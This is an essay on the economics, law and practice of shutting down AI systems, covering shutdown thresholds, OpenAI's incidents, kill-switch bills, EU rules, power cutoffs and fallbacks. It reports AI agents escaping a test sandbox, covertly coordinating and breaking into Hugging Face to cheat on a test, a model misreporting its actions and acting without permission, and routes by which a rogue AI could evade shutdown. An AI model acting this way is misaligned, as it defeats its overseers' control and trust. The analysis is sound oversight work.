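Shutting down the AI on every alarm would cause between five and six needless shutdowns for each misaligned system caught. If the AI reads scans or dispatches ambulances, some patients would die in each needless shutdown. At $200 billion per shutdown, the policy would still be worthwhile in this example, but at $2 trillion it would cost over three times as much as it saved.

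If officials act early and turn out to be wrong, fewer people may also listen to them next time. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It halted the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis, with roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The officials reasonably feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, but many people remembered the programme as a blunder.

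Lost trust can make a later shutdown less effective. If half the users of a dangerous open-weight model ignore the next warning, switching off the rest may avert only half the loss, which doubles the threshold for a shutdown. Staff may also hesitate to report an odd result if they expect their report to shut down the whole company the same day.

These objections are strong when a shutdown is long and people have no substitute, but weak when people only have to use last year's model for a week. In the second case, a false alarm does little harm and people soon forget it.

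### Why people delay even past the threshold

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts essay prompted by Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in 2023, argues that the people in charge of an off switch will avoid using it. Shareholders, employees and customers know exactly what they would lose from a shutdown. Everyone else would gain protection from a disaster of unknown size and likelihood, and hardly anyone lobbies for that.

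A developer's threshold for shutting down an AI differs from society's partly because the two stand to lose different amounts. Suppose a shutdown would cost the developer $50 billion, and a disaster would bankrupt it and wipe out shares worth $500 billion. A shutdown is then worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of disaster is above 10%, even if the threshold for society as a whole is 1%. The developer's directors could calculate correctly, act in their shareholders' interest and still leave the AI on far too long.

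The essay's best example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in unusually cold weather. NASA managers objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven people on board died. Normally the people who want to launch have to show that it is safe, but the engineers, who had data from only a few cold launches, later said they in effect had to prove it unsafe.

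If NASA had postponed the launch, as the essay points out, there would have been no explosion to prove the engineers right. Anyone who shuts down an AI at the right time would face the same problem. If the threshold is a 1% chance of disaster, a shutdown can be correct even though no disaster would have followed in 99 cases out of 100. The person who ordered it will then have a large bill and no evidence that the shutdown was needed.

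A lucky escape can also teach people to wait. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it would have delayed the mission. The essay describes managers who kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable until it was too late to move the rocket. The rocket survived the hurricane and launched successfully within a week, so the managers may have concluded that they had been right.

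One reader of the essay disagreed with its account of Altman's removal, arguing that many people supported the board while they presumed it had removed him for doing something bad, and turned against it only when no such reason emerged. The reader concluded that switching off an AI would work, "but you better have an actual reason to do it".

A clear explanation can help people accept a shutdown. Travellers accepted the closure of US airspace in 2001 because they could see why it was necessary, whereas OpenAI's board explained its removal of Sam Altman very poorly. But OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, since Altman's departure threatened a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. And a good reason to shut down an AI may not convince the people who depend on it. If the threshold for a shutdown is a 2% chance of catastrophe, a 3% chance justifies one, but many patients waiting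 for a scan would not accept that reason.

### What OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for ways to cheat on the test. Unlike the two government orders of 2026, this case involved misaligned AI.

Warning signs appeared weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents probing the internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that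 someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and by 13 July they had taken control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Dependence does not explain this delay, because no customer relied on the test. Suppose stopping it would have cost $1 million and a break-in $100 million. The threshold for stopping it would have been a 1% chance of a break-in, and the actual chance was surely higher once agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. The leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what the message board meant, and a different team had seen it in May. Even when a shutdown costs little, it may be delayed if the people who could order it don't recognise the danger.

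OpenAI moved much faster once it had linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all known work with the family of unreleased models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running and shut that down too. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* had warned that a company might overlook a copy in some little-used internal service.

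The company also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, while work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors, and says that the security work caused "great cost and delays" to research. Experts estimated that the investigation alone used $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

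OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol after agents running the model had run code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public file. OpenAI may have demanded stronger evidence against a model that people depended on, but it also had a safety reason to treat the two models involved differently. An unreleased model had done most of the damage, and the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. That result comes from the company that sells the model, and the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had failed.

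OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof, so that after the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Challenger engineers, by contrast, had to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out further protections. They include a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

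The 30-minute rule suits research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. It could cause more harm than it prevented if it were applied to the AI that ranks patients in an emergency department and staff weren't ready to take over.

### Stopping a model that nobody uses yet

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using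 outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in internal tests, without needing evidence that it was likely to cause a disaster. The model was unreleased, so customers lost nothing they already had. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). In July, OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

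OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful with GPT-6.1 Astra. Another incident so soon after July would have been embarrassing, and business customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Still, the case supports the view that it is easier to stop a model before anyone depends on it.

Waiting for evidence is also less disruptive at that stage. In early August OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks at a level the company classes as critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had done this before over cyber risks. Further testing confirmed the suspicion, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and the company released the model on 3 September with stronger protections. The delay gave OpenAI time to strengthen them without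 taking the model away from any customer.

A developer should therefore demand much better evidence of safety to release a new model than to keep an established one running. If cancelling a release costs everyone a total of $2 billion, and the possible loss is still $20 trillion, the developer should cancel when the chance of disaster exceeds 0.01%. In the earlier example, an AI that passes the first test still has a 0.1% chance of being misaligned and a 0.02% chance of causing a disaster. That risk is low enough to leave a vital AI on, but twice the threshold for cancelling a release.

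Tests before release cannot replace the ability to shut down later, because some faults appear only after months of wide use.

### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgment

If people choose the trigger for a shutdown in advance, while they are calm and nobody is losing money, it is harder for them to talk themselves into another week's delay. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common part of AI companies' safety policies, and some bills would write triggers into law. But a company may abandon its own trigger, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

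The essay on misbehaving AI recommends clear shutdown criteria and an independent official with the authority to apply them, like the range safety officer who destroys a rocket that has gone off course. That officer can measure the rocket's position every second and compare it with lines on a map, but nobody can measure misalignment this way. If a developer uses a single test score to trigger a shutdown, it may also end up training its models to pass that test, as Anthropic's researchers warned about blackmail scenarios.

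People using their judgment can consider facts that no rule anticipated. The agents' message board did not look like an ordinary security breach, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit existing incident categories. A rule written in April might have missed it, but the responders who used their judgment in June also got it wrong.

Many arrangements combine fixed rules with discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability, but lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. Helen Toner, who was on the board that removed Sam Altman, argues that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than pause for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, suggests that market pressure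 probably won't let them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major training run of the kind OpenAI paused, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

A trigger for shutting down a vital AI would probably work best if it started a short pause automatically and left the longer decision to people. The trigger could be fairly sensitive, since a false alarm would mean only a few days on the fallback. Someone with no financial stake in the AI would then have to approve turning it back on. The hospital's directors could have agreed years earlier that if the provider ever stopped vouching for the AI, staff would read urgent scans themselves for a week. The AI would then already have been off when the directors had to decide what to do in the second week.

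## Can the law require both continuous service and the power to shut down?

If the provider's warning triggered an agreed week without AI, the hospital's directors would have to ask whether they could lawfully proceed. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies have legal duties to keep their services running, and their suppliers often promise the same by contract. Legislators also want AI developers to be able to stop their models on command. The two demands conflict when a service cannot run without a particular AI. This could become more common, since *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

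### Duties to keep a service running

These are some of the main rules:

| Sector | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | NIS2 Directive, Article 21: backups, disaster recovery and crisis management | 42 CFR 482.15: an emergency plan, with training and tests; 42 U.S.C. 1395dd: examination and stabilising treatment for emergency patients |
| Finance | DORA, Article 11: a continuity policy and tested recovery plans | 17 CFR 242.1001: exchanges and clearing houses must plan to restart their most critical systems within two hours |
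| Electricity | Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Article 13: continuity measures and alternative supply chains | Federal Power Act, section 215: mandatory reliability standards |

None of these rules requires anyone to use AI. A hospital can comply with or without AI to read its scans, as long as patients get the care they need. Contracts can be stricter, because a supplier may promise that a particular system will be available 99.9% of the time. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so a week-long safety shutdown would break the promise unless the contract made an exception for it.

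Engineers meet such targets with redundancy. If one copy of a system is down 1% of the time, two copies that fail independently are both down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. When one copy stops responding, the other takes over automatically. This also happens when someone stops a copy deliberately, unless engineers have built in a way to distinguish a deliberate stop from a fault. A hospital's IT manager who stops the AI in one data centre might just move its work to another.

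### Who is liable if a shutdown causes harm?

If a government ordered a provider to stop a model and patients died as a result, it is unclear who would have to pay. No court seems to have ruled on such a case yet.

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act (28 U.S.C. 2680(a)) bars most claims over officials' policy judgements, so patients would rarely succeed against the government. The provider could argue that the shutdown order made it impracticable to fulfil its contracts, an excuse US courts often accept, but this argument is weaker if the provider's own carelessness led to the order. The hospital may be in the worst position, because it already had a duty to plan for emergencies and the order would not excuse having no plan.

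The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 7 lets courts consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective. But a patient harmed because the AI was off would still have to show that the defect, rather than the hospital's failure to prepare, caused the harm.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The provisions described here come from a text dated 13 July that Lieu's office published.

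The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular users or kinds of use, and shut the system down entirely. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. The hospital would have no duties under the bill, and neither would most developers of open-weight models. Lieu said the bill as written does not affect such models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

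The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. At least one of these things must already have happened outside testing:

- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
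- The AI hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last trigger could apply to the hospital's AI before anyone died, if the warning signs appeared in ordinary use. It is also very broad, because an agent that breaks a minor rule to finish a task might meet it.

Neither of the incidents that inspired the bill clearly fits these triggers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the break-in began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most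 powerful AI models* also concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The government could reply that escaped agents are no longer in a test. Officials feared that hostile users might misuse Fable 5, but none of the triggers mentions misuse by people.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The fine might be too small to deter a large company. The provider in the earlier example would lose $1.5 billion a month, or about $50 million a day, by obeying an order to switch off its main model. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which would probably be a stronger threat than the fine.

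### Does the bill protect essential services?

The bill deals with continuity mainly in its instructions for writing the detailed rules. The secretary must consider graduated responses to a credible risk, including slowing the AI down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. Another option is to move operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

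These protections are much weaker in the section on emergency orders. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not require the secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would do. Its list of emergency actions does not include moving customers to a backup, although the list is not exhaustive. The company must notify users as far as practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice period. It also does not say who would compensate users, and it does not protect a company from lawsuits for obeying an order.

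The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it.

Republicans have proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked it in September, when Senator John Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Any one senator can stop a bill under that procedure, so the failure is weak evidence of how a normal vote would go. Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September (McEachran, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the Emergency Button Act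 has become law.

### Stop and recall powers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already has rules on stopping AI systems, though much of the Act does not apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 allows providers to make the same systems robust through technical redundancy, including backups. A provider can do both if the stop button also stops the backups.

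Article 26 matters more to the hospital because it requires an organisation to suspend use of a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act makes no explicit exception for essential services. But EU product law defines such a risk as one beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, which gives the hospital some room to weigh the danger against the benefit.

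Article 93 lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to comply with their duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are effectively binding, because Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring them. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which might give customers time to prepare. Article 93 does not mention services that depend on the model, but EU law generally requires the Commission to act proportionately.

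The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment did not change the schedule for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
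| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 93 | 2 August 2026 |

The Commission can already recall a model across the EU, but until late 2027 the AI Act does not require hospitals to be able to stop the systems they have built on that model. Many systems already in use by then will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

### Cutting off the electricity

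If nobody could or would stop an AI through software, officials might try to cut its power. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US authorities could not do this both quickly and lawfully. They regard cutting power as the last of six steps, and the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
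|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or user | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it or revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet companies | One missed connection is enough |
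| Cut the power | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI runs abroad |

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented computers. The resulting agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false records of what it is doing. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help either, since such a firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the agent.

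The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the AI is running, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. If companies refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that a court order might take so long that the AI could copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move faster than people can find it.

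Backup power shows the conflict between continuity and shutdown. Data centres install generators so that hospitals and banks do not lose their records in a blackout, but the same generators would keep a rogue AI running. According to the paper, on-site power kept data centres going when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, describes a substation fire in Virginia in 2025 after which data centres used backup power for several days. The US Energy Department relied on this ability in July 2026, when it told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one firm tracks 12 planned projects that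 would get most of their power on site.

A cooperative operator could switch off the generators too, but that would also stop every other customer's software in the building, including whatever the hospital needed as a fallback.

### The case against kill switches

Law professor Derek Bambauer and co-author Thinh Nguyen oppose the AI Kill Switch Act in the Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. They imagine a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depends on those passwords would be useless. They also argue that a mandatory switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure, and they prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

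One new risk is that a hacker, or an official acting on bad evidence, could use the switch to stop an AI that hospitals need. CrowdStrike's faulty file showed how much damage one central mistake can do. However, the bill would not let the government shut down an AI directly. The secretary would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, and most providers can already cut off their users. An AI can also be dangerous without locking out its operators. The hospital's AI would not resist a shutdown, so a switch would work on it.

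Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the secretary, but it is much less clear about when a shutdown is justified, because "a goal that is not a goal intended" could describe both a catastrophe and an ordinary software fault. The secretary would have to tell them apart with little guidance from the text.

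The sponsors reply that the government will shut down AI systems anyway, and would do it worse without a law. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Congressman Lieu calls the June directive against Anthropic a blunt trade instrument with no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He compares his bill to the laws that let regulators recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. He also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability.

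Lieu is right that officials should not have to invent a procedure during an emergency, but his comparisons may make shutdowns look easier than they are. Shops have other food to sell after a recall, and most owners of a recalled car can keep driving it until a garage repairs it. The poll also shows support for having the capability, which doesn't mean that respondents would accept the loss of a hospital's AI.

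A closer comparison is the case of the millions of Philips breathing machines that were recalled in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down and enter patients' lungs. Philips told people with sleep apnoea to stop using the machines, but told those on life-sustaining ventilators to keep using them until they had spoken to their doctor. The exception made sense because the foam harmed patients slowly, whereas stopping ventilation could kill them at once. Regulators could not safely copy this exception, or the exemption of essential uses from a phase-out, for a misaligned AI without first checking how the AI might cause harm.

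### Attaching continuity to the service

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by requiring organisations to maintain a service by any safe means, rather than to keep a particular model running. The hospital group reads 200 scans a day with AI and can read 120 without it. If the law or its contracts required it to read all 200, it could not comply during a shutdown. If they instead required it to read every urgent scan within an hour, and 30 of the 200 were urgent, the radiologists it still has could probably do so, provided some worked at night.

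This would also change which kind of backup is worth buying. A second copy of the same model helps a supplier keep its promise to make that model available, but a hospital with a duty to read urgent scans would need a different model or people who can read them.

Contracts could treat a safety shutdown as a separate event from an outage. The provider would not owe a penalty for stopping in good faith, but it would have to warn customers quickly and offer an earlier version if a safe one existed. Providers would then have one less reason to delay a shutdown until they had stronger evidence of danger. The exception should not cover harm caused by the provider's own negligence, because that would reward careless testing.

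US electricity law offers a model for resolving the remaining conflict between duties. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a power station to run in an emergency, even if doing so breaks pollution limits. In 2015 Congress added that a company does not violate environmental law by doing what such an order requires. A similar clause for AI could protect a hospital from penalties for interrupted service when it obeys a shutdown order. It should apply only to hospitals that had a tested fallback, because otherwise they would have less reason to maintain one.

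The AI Kill Switch Act would need only a modest change to account for continuity. Congress could move the option of switching to a backup into the section on emergency orders and require the secretary to estimate the harm a shutdown would do. But the secretary should not have to wait until every customer has a working backup, because the least prepared organisations could then hold up a shutdown.

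## What keeps it possible to do without an AI system?

A law can require a hospital to keep treating patients while its AI is off, but the hospital must also be able to do so. Its directors need a retreat option, which is the maintained ability to stop using a system with consequences that people would accept. Most measures that preserve this ability are dull and fairly cheap, but an organisation has to take them before anything goes wrong.

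### A register of where AI is used

Managers first have to know what would stop if an AI system were switched off. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) recommends that financial firms list every AI component behind each important service and record how they could replace it. A component is substitutable if another model could take over in an acceptable time, degradable if the firm could carry on with fixed rules or manual work, and irreducible if the service would stop without it.

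Lists of the AI systems a firm uses tend to have gaps, because AI often comes inside a product the firm bought for another reason, or a team adds it to a workflow without telling anyone. A hospital's laboratory software, for example, might gain an AI feature in a routine update. Asking suppliers about AI at each contract renewal takes little effort, but their answers go out of date when the suppliers change models.

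Sorting the list by provider can reveal a dependence that no single entry shows. Shelby describes a firm that uses one company's model for customer service, internal tools and checking new customers' documents. The firm might manage without any one of these, but if the model became unavailable, it would lose all three on the same day.

### A minimum level of service

Managers then decide what must continue. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep enough capacity to provide a defined minimum service without AI, such as ranking patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. He finds that existing continuity law does not require this.

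The British electricity grid has a minimum of this kind. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* sets out how NESO, which operates the grid, will meet a new standard by 31 December 2026. The standard requires NESO to restore 60% of demand across all seven regions within 24 hours of a national blackout, and all demand within five days. Because the standard sets a quantity and a deadline, engineers can test whether they would meet it. A hospital setting a similar minimum for reading scans would need to choose its quantity carefully, because it could reach 60% by reading the easy scans and leaving the urgent ones.

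The minimum should also cover accuracy. Shelby warns that a model can get steadily worse while still answering on time, so monitoring only for outages would miss the decline. A fallback can get worse unnoticed in the same way. Setting a minimum costs little money, but managers have to say openly who would wait, and they may avoid arguing about that by choosing a standard so vague that any result meets it.

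### Falling back to a weaker model

Under a proposal called safe fallback, a provider that distrusts its newest model moves users to a weaker but more trusted one while it investigates. Suppose a model guards many companies' networks, and there are credible reports that copies of it are planning an attack together. The provider notifies its customers and redirects their requests to an older model, using prompts it has already adapted for that model. Customers put security staff on call, because the older model will miss more threats. Regulators could require providers and customers to prepare and test these steps, much as they require hospitals to have backup generators. Fable 5's users could fall back to Opus 4.8, although not all of their software switched to it automatically.

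The older model may share the flaw, especially if the developer trained both in the same way. Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on that set and seven on another, so changing provider may remove little of the overlap. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

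*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, so even independent models' errors would be somewhat correlated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such measurements depend on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they choose. Models can also make the same factual mistakes without sharing the same goals. These studies are a good reason to test a second model for a flaw found in the first, but weak evidence that the second would be misaligned too.

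The older model may also lack capacity. If it handled 5% of requests before the shutdown, it would suddenly have to handle twenty times as many. The provider could run it on the computers that ran the withdrawn model, but only if engineers have practised the change. The older model may also no longer suit the task if customers have since started sending longer documents or connecting new tools.

Organisations have other options:

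| Fallback | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Some computers and regular tests | It shares the flaw, or the whole provider is down |
| Second provider | Another contract and a second round of testing | Everyone moves there at once |
| Open-weight model on the organisation's own computers | Computers and staff to run it | It is weaker, or its developer trained it on the suspect model's output |
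| Simple rules | Someone to keep them up to date | They flag too many harmless cases and miss new tricks |
| Manual work | Wages and practice | People cannot handle the volume |

If all advanced AI were switched off, only the rules and the manual work would be certain to remain. Any open-weight model that the shutdown order allowed would also remain.

### An example with payments

Suppose a bank's AI screens 1 million payments a day and holds 5,000 of them (0.5%) for people to check. The bank has 50 checkers who can each review 100 a day, which is just enough to keep up. When the AI is switched off, the bank can return to its old rules, which hold 3% of payments, or use a smaller model that holds 1%.

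| | Payments held per day | Growth in backlog per day | Backlog after 10 days | Checkers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Smaller model | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| Old rules | 30,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 300 |

After ten days on the old rules, a newly held payment would wait 50 days for a check. Turning the AI back on would not clear the backlog, because the staff would spend all their time checking the 5,000 payments it holds each day. Clearing the backlog would take 50 days with 50 extra checkers. Using the smaller model instead of the old rules would have cut that time to ten days.

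The bank could also relax its limits. Suppose 80% of the payments that the old rules hold are for less than $100. If the bank releases those unchecked, 6,000 a day remain, and it needs ten extra checkers instead of 250. If 1% of the 24,000 released payments are fraudulent and average $50, the bank loses $12,000 a day, while 240 more checkers at $200 a day would cost $48,000. But criminals would soon learn to stay under $100, so this might work for days rather than months. With the smaller model, the bank would need only 25 extra checkers if it released a quarter of the held payments.

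All of this assumes the bank still has its old rules. Shelby considers a firm that replaced its rules with an AI and then scrapped them, which left the AI irreducible. Keeping the rules takes some programmers' time. Once a month, the bank can also run the rules on the previous day's payments to learn how many they would hold, before it has to rely on them.

### Keeping people able to do the work

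Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let the manual process lapse. A working fallback needs employees who know how to do the work manually and do it often enough to stay good at it.

The evidence on how quickly doctors lose such skills has become more mixed since the Polish colonoscopy study. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) gave 13 Norwegian doctors an AI that spots polyps and later took it away. Over 5,013 procedures, neither experienced nor inexperienced doctors did detectably worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients while using the AI, but did not clearly keep the gain.

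The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% in the Polish study, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%, so the two ranges overlap. The AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

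Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and they tend to keep their hand skills better than mental ones such as situational awareness. In a NASA-led study of 16 airline pilots, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, hand skills stayed strong even in those who rarely practised. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), however, 126 pilots flew a landing approach manually, and their accuracy varied with how much practice and training they had. If doctors resemble the NASA pilots, hospital staff should practise deciding which patient is sickest as well as filling in the paper forms.

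According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, many airlines let pilots occasionally turn off the automation to practise. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends a similar approach for surgeons, with periodic assessments of how well they work without AI. If an unaided reading takes a radiologist six minutes instead of four, reading 20 of the hospital group's 200 daily scans unaided would add 40 minutes of work a day. The AI could check those scans afterwards, so patients would lose little. But busy departments would be tempted to skip the practice.

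These skills are hard to teach once the system is off. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a survey of surgical trainees after an attack on a trauma centre. Trainees who were good with digital systems struggled to adapt to manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them while treating patients.

### Shutting down in stages

An AI agent may have work in progress when people decide to stop it. Perez points out that stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already sent to other programs, while an agent that loses one tool may try another. A shutdown procedure could therefore have these steps:

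1. Block actions that nobody can undo, such as transferring money or permanently deleting records.
2. Move essential work to the fallback, starting with the most urgent.
3. Stop the model and the programs that act on its output.
4. Revoke its passwords and give its unfinished tasks to named people.
5. Save the records of what it did where it cannot alter them.

This order is appropriate when a warning is uncertain. If the AI is already doing serious harm, staff should stop it first and accept the disruption, so they need to know who is allowed to make that decision, even at night.

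Perez also recommends building a delay into some of the AI's actions before anyone suspects a problem. A bank might hold an AI's large transfers for an hour to give people time to intervene. This would also make every honest customer wait an hour, and some actions, such as releasing an urgent medicine, cannot be delayed.

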